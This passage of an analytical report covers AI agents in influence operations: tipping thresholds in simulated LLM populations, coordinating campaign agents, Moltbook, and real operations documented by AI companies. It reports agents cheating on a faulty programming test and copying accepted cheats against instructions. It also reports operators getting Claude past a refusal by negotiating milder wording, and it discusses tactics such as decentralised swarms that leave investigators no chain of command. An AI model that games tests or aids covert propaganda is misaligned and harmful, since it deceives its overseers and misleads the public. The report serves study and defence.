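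Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the critical mass in both directions for every pair of eight emotion words, using four models and a mathematical approximation for large populations. These are three of the pairs for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B:

| Switch | Critical mass | Critical mass for the reverse switch |
|---|---|---|
| From "sadness" to "joy" | 3% | over 63% |
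| From "joy" to "anger" | 21% | 29% |
| From "trust" to "anticipation" | 0% (the population switched by itself) | impossible at any size |

A convention's resistance to one rival is therefore weak evidence of its resistance to another. An attacker who cannot replace convention A with B directly may be able to go through a third convention, C. Suppose that switching a population directly from A to B requires a committed minority of 40%, while switching from A to C requires 15% and from C to B requires 20%. A single group of agents that promotes C and then B needs to make up only 20% of the population. Even two separate groups, each responsible for one step, need only 35% in total.

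Flint and colleagues found such detours, including some that led to conventions that no direct campaign could establish, but they were rare. Fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate word needed fewer agents in total than the direct switch. They were also less common than they would be if the same thresholds were shuffled at random among the pairs.

In one population of Qwen agents with three words to choose from, committed agents had to make up 17% of the population to move it from "sadness" to "fear". Only 14% were needed if they first promoted "surprise" for a short time, but if they promoted it for too long, the population settled on "surprise". Sometimes a third word lowered the share needed just by being available, even if no one promoted it.

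The closest human parallel that Flint and colleagues mention is a study of female genital cutting in Somalia, which examined whether an intermediate practice would help people abandon the existing one or become entrenched itself.

### The position of committed agents in a network

In all these experiments, any member could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of 10,000 agents in networks where each could interact only with its neighbours. The agents' choices came from four models, including GPT-4o, and the competing words were pairs such as "man" and "woman". In the most unequal network, half the agents had four or five neighbours, while the best-connected 2.5% averaged about 55.

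The critical mass depended heavily on where the committed agents were in the network. The last column of the table below is a rough calculation from the average number of neighbours in each group.

| Position of the committed agents | Median critical mass, as a share of agents | Approximate share of all network links |
|---|---|---|
| The best-connected agents | 3% | 16% |
| Random positions | 16% | 16% |
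| The least-connected agents | 35% | 17% |

The share of agents varies more than tenfold, but the share of links hardly changes. In this network, the outcome depended on how much of the population's interaction involved a committed agent. The medians combine several models and many word pairs, and individual cases differ widely.

Networks also changed how many randomly placed committed agents were needed to replace a convention. For Phi-4, replacing the stronger of two words took a median of 29% of the population when everyone could meet and 13% when each agent had four neighbours. For GPT-4o the share fell from 17% to 12%, but for Llama 3.1 it rose from 24% to 31%. Results from populations where everyone can meet can therefore overstate or understate how stable a convention is.

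Moving around a network can also help a committed minority. Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026), in *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, simulated ordinary agents that copied the majority around them and committed agents that could swap places with a neighbour. In many set-ups the committed agents always won eventually, and moving more often did the most to speed them up. A fake account that joins one community after another might have a similar advantage. But the ordinary agents in this model have no preferences of their own and no commitment to the old convention.

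### Conformity among aligned agents

A committed minority can also change the political positions that AI agents state, even when the agents earn nothing by matching each other. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political or social. They showed an agent a list of the other agents' opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agents had no memory of earlier choices.

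A single formula fitted nearly all the results. Let *d* be the share of agents that support the first opinion minus the share that support the second. The probability that an agent picks the first opinion is

*P* = ½ {1 + tanh[*β*(*d* + *h*)]},

where *β* measures how strongly the model follows the majority and *h* measures its own leaning. For example, with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, an agent in an evenly divided group picks the first opinion 69% of the time. If 80% of the others support the second opinion, that falls to 17%. A group with these values can stay on the side it leans against, because each agent keeps following the rest. With *β* = 2, this can happen whenever *h* is between −0.27 and 0.27.

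Agents running on Google's Gemma 3 27B leaned towards "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification", and evenly divided groups always moved that way. But when 90% of the agents started on the other side, almost every group stayed there. In another test, 50 agents that favoured self-identification were joined by 35 that always held the opposite view. The group switched, and it did not switch back after the 35 had left. On renewable energy, where the model's leaning was stronger, even 225 agents with a fixed opposing view had no lasting effect.

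De Marzo and colleagues estimate that groups could get stuck in this way on more than 60% of the opinion pairs for Gemma, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. In some cases, a group of 50 would switch after fewer than five stubborn agents joined. The researchers use "collective misalignment" to describe a group holding a position its members would not reach from an even start, whether or not that position is wrong.

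These results matter for any system in which AI agents take cues from one another, because testing each agent alone would not reveal the problem, but they are weak evidence about people. Ashery and colleagues warn that if collective biases like the one they found prove specific to language models, researchers should be careful about using agents to simulate human societies. The threshold also ranges from 2% to 67% depending on the model and the letter, so it cannot be a general law about people.

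### From names to political norms

Politics differs greatly from these experiments. In the naming experiment, participants had no reason to care which name won, and they lost money whenever they failed to match. Someone who disagrees with a stranger about immigration usually loses nothing, and may gain approval from friends. Political norms also involve sanctions, values and authority, which Shymanski and colleagues leave out of their model. They say the model applies most directly to norms that work like conventions.

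Interests can make a norm easier or harder to change. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a laboratory experiment that comes closer to politics, because participants had to weigh the pressure to conform against preferences that gradually shifted away from the existing norm. Shymanski and colleagues cite it as evidence that measurable features of a population can predict its tipping point.

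Centola and colleagues' simulations suggest that a false majority would be most dangerous when many people already favour a view privately but think it is unacceptable, because a small minority may then be enough to bring it into the open. The Pittsburgh participants who donated to an anti-immigration group in private, but were less willing to do so in public, were in this situation. Fake accounts promoting a view that most people dislike would have to overcome people's private preferences.

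Political opponents can be committed too. *Analysis of the high dimensional naming game with committed minorities* (2015) extends the naming game to several committed minorities that promote different opinions. A rough calculation with Centola and colleagues' memory rule suggests that if a quarter of the group never gives up the old convention, the critical mass for the new one rises from 24% to about 29%. The new convention can then spread to at most the other three quarters of the group. If half the group is committed to the old convention, the new one can never gain a majority.

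Group identity may also make a convention harder to replace. Flint and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Ehret and colleagues on how group identities can undermine tipping. People who associate a new view with the other party may hold the old view more firmly as the new one spreads.

Estimates from real societies do not establish how large a committed minority must be. Ashery and colleagues cite proposed thresholds of 30–40% for gender conventions in corporate leadership and as little as 0.3% for some linguistic and social changes. These changes have many causes, and it is hard to tell afterwards who was committed or whether a smaller group would have failed.

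### What a fake account must do to count

Centola and colleagues suggest that their findings could help explain how governments use covert commenters, such as China's "50 Cent Party", to influence online discussion. But their software handled most of what an operator would have to do, by giving confederates as many partners as anyone else and showing every participant what the confederates had typed. Participants could not ignore or block them.

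On a social network, an operator has to win that attention first. Readers also have to believe the account belongs to a member of the group whose norm the operator wants to change. If people in Pittsburgh think an account belongs to a Texan, its posts may change what they believe about Texans but not what they believe about their neighbours. Finally, readers have to believe the operator's accounts belong to different people.

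Even if an operator manages all this, the share of fake accounts in a group can differ from the share of a person's contacts that are fake. Suppose a resident hears 30 political remarks a week from family, friends and colleagues, and 10 from a local online group with 1,000 accounts.

| Fake accounts in the group | Share of the group's posts they write | Fake remarks the resident hears |
|---|---|---|
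| 250 (25%) | 25% | 2.5 of 40 (6%) |
| 10 (1%) | 80% | 8 of 40 (20%) |

The resident would hear more than three times as much from the ten busy accounts as from the 250 ordinary ones. De Marzo and colleagues make the same point about AI agents, which respond to the opinions they observe and not to the true make-up of the population. A minority that posts more, or that a platform's algorithm promotes, can therefore have the effect of a larger one.

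However, posting more often has a limited effect on people. Participants in the naming experiment could not tell whether they had met the same partner before, so repeated messages from one partner counted as much as messages from different partners. Members of an online group can see who is posting, and may treat eight posts from two accounts as the opinions of two people. They may also give more weight to a friend than to a stranger.

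The Russian campaign of 2016 made up far less than 25% of most people's contacts. Eady and colleagues counted posts from Russian accounts, news media and politicians in the timelines of their sample. Even in the campaign's last month, Russian accounts supplied less than 3% of these posts in the average timeline, and their share would be smaller if it included friends' posts and offline conversations. An operator would have a better chance of making up a quarter of someone's contacts in a small online community whose members rarely discuss the subject elsewhere.

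## How language-model agents coordinate with one another

An operator who wants to supply a large share of what people in a small online community read needs many accounts that promote the same views without looking like copies of one another. In an AI swarm, the agents would handle much of this coordination themselves. Researchers have tested this mainly in simulations where every participant, including the audience, is a language model. Agents in these simulations coordinate with little instruction, but the results are only weak evidence that coordination makes a campaign more effective with people.

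### The parts of a coordinating agent

An agent that runs a social media account starts with a persona. Its memory stores the account's posts and any replies and shares they received, which serve as feedback for its next action. At each turn, the software shows the model its persona, its memory and some recent posts. The model then chooses an action, such as writing a post, replying, sharing, following an account or doing nothing.

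Coordination requires some link between agents, which may be only a common goal. Agents may also know which accounts are their teammates, exchange messages on a private channel, read a shared record of what the others have tried, or take guidance from a manager. Suppose one agent's joke about a mayor attracts 50 replies. An agent with only the same goal would share the joke if it happened to see it. An agent that knew its teammates could look for their posts. Agents with a private channel could agree that one would write more jokes while the others answered the replies.

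### Three levels of shared knowledge

In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) compared three such arrangements on a simulated platform modelled on X. Ten campaign agents promoted a political candidate and a hashtag that only they knew at the start. Another 40 agents played ordinary users, half of whom shared the campaign's politics. All 50 agents ran on Llama 3.3 70B. In each of 50 rounds, they received recommended posts and could post, comment, share, follow or stay silent.

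In the common-goal version, the campaign agents did not know who else was working for the campaign. In the known-teammates version, they had one another's names. In the collective-planning version, they also reviewed their results every five rounds and each proposed three ideas. A separate agent then ranked the proposals and sent the five most popular back to the team. The researchers ran each version three times.

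| | Common goal | Known teammates | Collective planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of campaign agents' re-shares that went to teammates' posts | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Similarity of campaign agents' posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Overlap in which posts they re-shared | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Average cascade size | 3.84 | 4.26 | 4.56 |
| Re-shares by ordinary agents, per campaign post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
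| Audience diversity | 0.624 | 0.616 | 0.613 |

Ordinary agents' posts had a similarity score of 0.61–0.63, where 1 would mean that the software could measure no difference in meaning. The overlap in what these agents re-shared was 0.11. A cascade is a post and all the re-shares and replies that follow from it.

Campaign agents supported one another about as much when they knew their teammates as when they planned together. Knowing their teammates helped them less than planning did in reaching others, producing only about three-fifths of the total gain in cascade size and in re-shares by ordinary agents.

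The campaign attracted more re-shares but not a broader audience. Its audience diversity score, which is higher when engagement is spread more evenly across the ordinary agents, did not grow. Comments from ordinary agents also stayed at about one for every three campaign posts.

Most of the coordination appeared even when the agents knew nothing about their teammates. Each campaign agent had nine teammates among the 49 other accounts, so if everyone posted equally often, about 18% of random re-shares would have been of teammates' posts. For the campaign agents, it was 82%. The secret hashtag probably helped, because at first only teammates used it.

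In a later version of the paper with the same title, Orlando, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran each arrangement ten times and found nearly the same shares: 83%, 96% and 95%. The hashtag appeared in more posts as coordination increased, but individual ordinary agents did not adopt it significantly sooner or after fewer exposures. The figures for hashtag use, re-shares by ordinary agents and audience diversity are identical in the two versions, so they may still come from the original three runs.

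In the headline of Ballon (2026), *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, the University of Southern California said the work showed that agents can coordinate propaganda "without human direction". No person chose the agents' actions during the simulation, but the instructions that named their teammates also told the agents to coordinate with them. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of knowing one's teammates from the effect of being told to work with them. A version that gave the agents the names without the order would separate the two effects.

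### Central and decentralised control

In collective planning, a central agent ranked the proposals, while agents in the known-teammates version made their own decisions. The comparison suggests that a small team gains little from a central coordinator. In the ten-run version, the average cascade size was 4.37 with the coordinator and 4.22 without it, a difference smaller than the usual variation between runs.

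A coordinator may matter more when agents cannot see most of what their teammates do. Orlando and colleagues also ran a simulation with 100 campaign agents and 400 ordinary ones, in which agents acted less often. Planning raised the overlap in re-shared posts from 0.32 to 0.40, but the average cascade size rose only slightly, from 2.67 to 2.71. They report only one simulation of this size.

In *IO Factory*, Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a larger simulation with permanent central control. A manager agent receives summaries of the campaign's progress and privately sends guidance to 1,000 operator agents, but never posts itself. The audience is 10,000 simulated civilians. The campaign passes through ten phases, from studying the audience to spreading the message, adjusting the plan and evaluating the results.

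The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and paired every run with one that had no operators or manager. They measured opinions on a scale from 0 to 10. One campaign raised both trust in Russia and support for eating insects by 0.13 points relative to the paired runs. Another lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34 points.

These shifts depend on a rule that the researchers wrote. Each time a civilian encounters a post, the simulation changes the civilian's opinion by

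Δ = *p* × *τ* × *u* × *r* × *λ* × *d* × *γ*

Here *p* is a language model's rating of how persuasive the post is, *τ* is the civilian's trust in its source, and *u* is a weight for that civilian. The factor *r* discounts repeated exposure to the same post, *λ* sets how fast the opinion can change, *d* gives the direction, and *γ* is that model's confidence. For example, if *p* = 0.5, *τ* = 0.4, *λ* = 0.1, *γ* = 0.8 and the other factors are 1, one post moves the opinion by 0.016 points. Eight different such posts would move it by 0.13. Doubling *λ* would double the effect even if the campaign stayed the same.

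Olejnik and colleagues say that their results do not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation is more informative about how far a campaign's posts spread under given platform rules. About half the civilians interacted with an operator's content. In the campaign against public institutions, 43% of the measured civilian posts were about that topic by the end, compared with 4% for the other campaign's two topics combined. However, the researchers did not measure how often civilians raised these topics without a campaign.

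The simulation also does not show how much the manager contributed, because every run with operators had a manager. A run with the same 1,000 operators but no manager would allow that comparison.

### Agreement without a leader

Agents can also reach agreement when nobody has given them a common goal. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) divided groups of agents evenly between two meaningless opinions, labelled with letters. Each agent saw the others' opinions before choosing its own. In groups of 50, agents running on GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku never did.

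Most models also followed the formula from those later experiments, but without a leaning towards either opinion, which the researchers cancelled out by swapping the labels at random. Only *β*, the strength of the pull towards the majority, remains. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent dissents with probability

1/(*e*^(2*β*) + 1) ≈ *e*^(−2*β*).

A group of *N* agents therefore has about *N* × *e*^(−2*β*) dissenters at any time. This number falls below one when *β* is greater than ½ ln *N*, which is also the threshold De Marzo and colleagues derive for quick agreement. With *β* = 2, a group of 50 has about one dissenter and often none, so it soon reaches full agreement. A group of 1,000 has about 18 and would almost never agree completely.

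For most of the models, *β* also fell as the group grew. The researchers estimated that the largest group that could agree was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. They found no limit for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in groups of up to 1,000. The largest groups were also tested the least, and the time GPT-4 Turbo took to agree in a group of 1,000 comes from a single run.

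*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes the limit to perception, because models in large groups misread narrow majorities but still recognise a 75% majority. This explanation is less certain because De Marzo and colleagues had found no major difference in how well models counted items in longer lists. The limit may also be disappearing. De Marzo and colleagues' later study of aligned agents tested three newer models in groups of 20 to 500 and found that *β* stayed about the same or rose slightly with group size.

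A swarm could settle on a hashtag or a target without a leader by following the majority. This would save the operator very little time at the start of a campaign, since choosing a hashtag takes a minute. It would be more useful if events forced hundreds of unsupervised accounts to change course. But following a majority is a simple skill, and in Dolan (2026), *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, De Marzo warns that it does not show whether agents can divide up work or reason about one another's intentions.

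The same tendency makes language models questionable substitutes for a human audience. In the first version of Orlando and colleagues' study, more than 80% of the ordinary agents who shared the campaign's politics adopted its hashtag after ten exposures. People may be harder to influence, partly because they care who is speaking. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), people and agents communicated in pairs over 40 rounds, and people were less willing to adopt the words of partners they believed were AI. This reluctance weakened when agents made up a large share of the group.

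The simulated campaigns also had unusually favourable conditions. In Orlando and colleagues' simulations, campaign agents made up a fifth of all accounts, and the platform had no moderators and never suspended an account. IO Factory had one campaign account for every ten civilian accounts.

### Copying what works

Agents that can read one another's work may also copy tactics that nobody told them to use. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass a test and required agents to report any task they could not complete.

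When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents whose record included an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats reduced copying but did not stop it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw them cheated. This suggests agents copied partly because they saw a working method in the record, and partly because they took the "accepted" label as permission.

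Vaid also arranged agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after it started cheating to 30% three rounds later. Where honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%. Cheating did not spread on a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rules. Behaviour also differed between models. Most experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

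Agents in a swarm with a shared record might spread tactics in a similar way. If one account's post escaped a platform's spam filter, the other agents could see its wording and the result in the record. This is an extrapolation, since Vaid tested only programming tasks, where a cheat passes or fails at once. A political post may get few replies because of its wording, its timing or a busy news day, so agents would find it harder to learn which tactics work. An operator could also lose control of the campaign if agents copied tactics that made the network easier to find.

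### Moltbook and the people behind its agents

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. It seemed to show agents organising themselves outside a laboratory. They formed thousands of communities and appeared to found a religion called Crustafarianism. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 10 March that Meta was acquiring the site.

It soon became unclear how much of this the agents had done themselves. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts controlling the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, an average of about 88 each. A security flaw also let people post as any agent.

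Li tried to separate human from automated activity by the timing of posts. The software that most agents used activated them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so Li treated regular posting as a sign of autonomy and irregular posting as a sign that a person was prompting the agent. Li measured regularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. An agent that always waits four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of one, one and ten hours scores above 1.

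Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8% as human-influenced (scores above 1). The rest were ambiguous. None of the six viral phenomena that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts wrote 32% of all comments, often less than a second apart, before the site intervened.

Li's best evidence for the method comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular posters returned first, making up 88% of those who posted in the first six hours. But posting regularity was unrelated to how promotional an agent's posts were or to the characteristics of its owner's account, and a person can also schedule spam every four hours. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people write the files that set a Moltbook agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, so even a regular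 poster may be carrying out a person's plan. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) concludes that public data alone cannot show how much of the activity humans prompted.

In *MoltGraph*, Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu (2026) looked for coordination on the site by identifying bursts in which several agents commented or voted on the same post within a short time. About 98% of these bursts lasted less than a day. Posts with a burst had six times as many early interactions as similar posts without one, and appeared in 3.4 times as many of the researchers' snapshots of the site's feeds.

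The first difference is partly true by definition, because a post needs a burst of early interactions to count as coordinated. The visibility result is more informative, but a post that many agents independently found interesting would also attract an early burst and appear in more feeds. Mukherjee and colleagues note that nobody has verified which episodes were really coordinated.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), which covers about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook, found that a few posts attracted most of the attention and that interest in a post faded over time, as on human forums. But the agents rarely conversed. Li found that 94% of comments were replies to the original post rather than to another comment, and that agents seldom commented on the posts of agents who had commented on theirs. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that much of the activity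 may be a shallow imitation of human interaction. So far, Moltbook is better evidence that a few people can run many agents than that agents organise themselves.

### What agents add to a scripted network

None of these studies compared coordinating agents with a scripted bot network, so the case that agents would do better than one operator running many scripts rests mostly on argument.

Agents could divide the work, with some looking for suitable discussions while others write posts or answer critics. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) cites research in which small groups of agents worked more effectively by dividing tasks. Orlando and colleagues' agents suggested that each cover a different aspect of the message, but their posts became more alike. In the ten-run version, similarity rose from 0.86 with only a common goal to 0.91 with collective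 planning, which could make such a team easier to detect.

Agents could also adapt to feedback, unlike a fixed script. In Orlando and colleagues' study, teams that planned together and used feedback got more re-shares from ordinary agents, but it is unclear whether the planning or the feedback helped.

Feedback can also make agents repetitive. One agent in Orlando and colleagues' study wrote that it was repeating a message because an earlier version had attracted engagement. Earlier research that Li cites found that about a third of messages on Moltbook were copies of viral templates. Conversations there also drifted, and the distinctive features of an opening post faded by half within one level of replies. When Orlando and colleagues tried several smaller models, the agents often failed to write posts that fitted the campaign. An operator who wanted hundreds of personas to stay varied and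 on message for months would probably still have to supervise them.

Decentralised agents would also leave investigators no chain of command to trace between accounts. If agents know their teammates and respond to one another's public posts, they don't need private messages, and losing one account does not stop the others. But somebody has to open the accounts, pay for the computing, set the goal and tell the agents who their teammates are. Investigators could look for records of that preparation at the platform or the AI company.

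## AI-run influence operations found in 2025 and 2026

Real influence operations now use AI for much of their work, but the known ones give it less freedom than it had in the simulations. People usually make the plan, and a model writes, translates or rewrites the material. A few operators have also let a model decide how fake accounts react to each post, or had it hold conversations in a real person's name.

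Much of the evidence comes from AI companies, which can see what operators ask their models to do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes nine influence operations from the period December 2025 to August 2026. All nine used the company's Claude models, but none used the most capable, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

### Influence for sale

LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France, ran about 70 fake news sites, each with a matching X account. More than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories and spread them. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, for readers on six continents.

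Anthropic could not establish who paid. The network took different political sides in different places, which suggests several clients. The 318 articles that dealt with the Democratic Republic of Congo typically took its government's side, so one or more clients may have had a stake in the country's conflict with Rwanda. These articles made up less than 4% of the total, so the conflict cannot explain most of the output. Some of the rest may have been published only to make the sites look like real newsrooms.

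Claude wrote original articles and rewrote real journalists' stories with a political slant, sometimes slanting one story in opposite directions for different audiences. LKM's people set up the sites, chose the slant and invented the reporters named as authors. Their prompts fixed the format, length and number of links so software could publish Claude's answers automatically. On 11 September 2025, the sites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes.

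This was a bot network rather than a swarm under Schroeder and colleagues' definition, because the accounts followed a central plan and showed no sign of adapting to readers. Anthropic put the operation in Category Two on the Breakout Scale because it found little engagement from real people.

BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, used Claude to build an election platform aimed mainly at Malaysia. It sold access to the platform, but Anthropic does not identify a buyer. One request was for a million artificial views for the Malaysian prime minister's account. The operators also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success. Neither detail proves that the prime minister or the government paid for anything.

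Claude helped the operators of one influence campaign build a system that used census data and millions of voter records to target divisions over race, religion and royalty in all 222 Malaysian constituencies. Claude also helped them build and run about 1,000 fake X accounts, which behaved like ordinary accounts for a while before joining the campaign. It rewrote local news stories for a fake outlet called Malaysia Pulse, which also republished Russian and Chinese state media reports without naming the source.

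The operators chose whom to promote or attack and set how many artificial views each target should get. When Claude refused a request, as it did after identifying one document as political defamation, they negotiated milder wording and carried on. Anthropic rated this operation Category Two as well.

Artificial views can help create a false appearance of majority support without any argument, because readers may take a high view count as a sign of public approval. The operators' dashboard showed millions of views or likes for one senior official's account, but Anthropic could not verify the figures. Clients would also have difficulty verifying them, and a company that sells influence has a reason to exaggerate.

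Other sellers combine politics with ordinary marketing. A Kenyan operator used the same template for political posts and retail brands. OpenAI's February threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), describes a for-hire operator in Pakistan who worked on a campaign in Argentina to defend Konstantin Rudnev, an alleged Russian cult leader. The campaign's instructions called for 20 posts a day from each fake account. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, drafted plans for campaigns in Africa, and the most ambitious would have cost up to $600,000 a year. Clients who buy influence do not have to build their own network, and they can deny any connection with the one they hire.

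### More output from existing operations

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covered ten cases, including comment spam that apparently came from the Philippines. By its October 2025 update, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and hacking groups as well as influence operations. It found that these networks were repeatedly fitting AI into their existing methods. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and now investigates such networks for OpenAI, described this to the broadcaster WPTV as "new tools to do the same old job".

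Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a propaganda site with ties to Russia. After the site adopted generative AI, it produced more disinformation and covered a broader range of subjects. In a survey experiment with articles from before and after the change, the researchers found that the AI-assisted articles were still persuasive.

The study shows that AI can raise a real operation's output without an obvious loss of quality. However, it compares one site before and after the change, so new staff or a larger budget could account for part of the increase. The survey also gave readers the articles, whereas the site would have to attract readers itself. If a site doubles its output from 20 articles a day to 40 but has the same visitors, and each still reads two articles, its influence will hardly change.

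### Stations, news sites and popular accounts

In Anthropic's report, the operation with the clearest route to real people used a radio station, Radio Lengo Songo. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, supplied topics and pro-Russian, anti-French talking points. Claude turned them into scripts and posts, which the station broadcast daily. According to the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary Wagner Group created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic concluded that the Russian state directed the operation.

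Claude also wrote employment contracts there that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and it recommended which staff to keep or dismiss. The operator wanted it to name real people as militants to provoke the security forces into acting against them, but Claude refused.

Anthropic rated the operation Category Four, two categories above the French and Malaysian networks, but gave no audience figures. A station can also reach people whom fake accounts cannot. Schroeder and colleagues cite estimates that 36% of people in Africa used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. In a recent survey of 38 African countries, radio was the most widely used news source.

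OpenAI placed two operations at the low end of Category Four because news sites had published their articles. One was the campaign for Rudnev in Argentina. The other, which probably originated in Russia, placed commentary in African media under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, a scholar who does not seem to exist. Both drew little response on social media. Category Four requires mainstream news coverage, so these ratings are not independent evidence that news outlets matter more than fake accounts.

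In the Rybar operation, one user had ChatGPT write seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. The most viewed had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The same prompt produced both tweets, so the account probably mattered more than the writing. Follower counts do not explain the whole gap, though, because the larger account had about 700 times as many followers but its tweet had more than 2,600 times as many views.

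Some operators try to create their own authoritative-looking sources. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel, whose "sovereignty index" rated Russia favorably. Of 36 articles that OpenAI checked on the institute's website, 34 were copied from other publications, some with the wrong author's name. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site. These posts typically had few views, but related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, and OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

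### China's operators and the GoLaxy documents

China's influence operations still need staff, despite cheap AI. OpenAI's February report describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked the model to edit progress reports on "cyber special operations". According to these reports, 300 people worked on influence operations in the user's province alone, and other provinces had similar teams. They used thousands of accounts and experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, Chinese models that anyone can download and run privately. Nimmo called the effort "industrialized", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026).

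In October 2025, a user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI found matching posts on several platforms, but most of the posts had no engagement, and the most popular YouTube video had four views.

One progress report counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments, and some of those shares and comments could have come from the operation's own accounts.

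Other progress reports claimed that harassment had led some dissidents to post less or give up. Officials describing their own work have reason to claim success, and three of the accounts they targeted were still active at the end of November 2025. But OpenAI takes the claims seriously because the user also described physical and psychological harassment offline.

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, describe a more automated approach. Goldstein and Benson published them through Vanderbilt University in *The GoLaxy Documents*. The leak runs to 399 pages, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). In the documents, GoLaxy claims that its Smart Propaganda System can reshape public opinion on behalf of the Chinese government, according to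 a New York Times report in the AI Incident Database. A Lawfare discussion with the two researchers describes how the system collects millions of pieces of data a day, builds psychological profiles and creates personas.

According to Defense One (2025), the researchers found that GoLaxy had run campaigns against Hong Kong and Taiwan. The company had also collected data on members of the US Congress, but no direct campaigns had yet come to light, according to Firstpost. In a Salt Lake Tribune essay (2025), Goldstein and Benson wrote that AI-driven propaganda was already operational. A GoLaxy representative denied that the company had developed a bot network or tools for profiling individuals, and said that no government body controlled it.

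The documents are good evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to build or sell, but weaker evidence of what its personas did, since a company may overstate its abilities to potential clients. The Hong Kong campaign also concerned the 2020 protests, more than two years before ChatGPT's release, so it offers little evidence about personas run by today's models.

GoLaxy belongs to a larger industry. The German Marshall Fund's *Outsourcing Influence* (2026) describes a Chinese system in which private firms carry out censorship, surveillance and propaganda for the state. The operators behind the posts about American data centres probably worked for such a firm, according to OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

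### The November 2026 midterms

Before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes, both Democrats on their chambers' intelligence committees, told Politico that Russia was running an online campaign to discredit candidates for Congress. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote for Democrats* (2026) reports that the campaign used deepfakes (AI-generated imitations) of celebrities to deliver that message.

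*How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) describes videos with the logos of the New York Times and ABC News that falsely claimed celebrities had taken money to support Democrats. Some appeared to show stars such as Julia Roberts discussing the subject. Bloomberg linked fake election videos to a Russian operation known as Matryoshka and found signs that someone had inflated their view counts. The Malaysian platform had also offered to inflate view counts. Storm-1516, which researchers linked to the false video about James Talarico, was active as well.

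Gordon also writes that most pro-Kremlin bots are now AI chatbots and that Russia creates them by the thousands. The findings from Bloomberg and Politico do not establish this, because they concern fake videos, inflated view counts and the choice of targets, none of which requires accounts that remember conversations or adapt to replies. They also do not show whether voters came to believe the stories, or came to think that more of their fellow citizens believed them.

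### How close the operations came to a swarm

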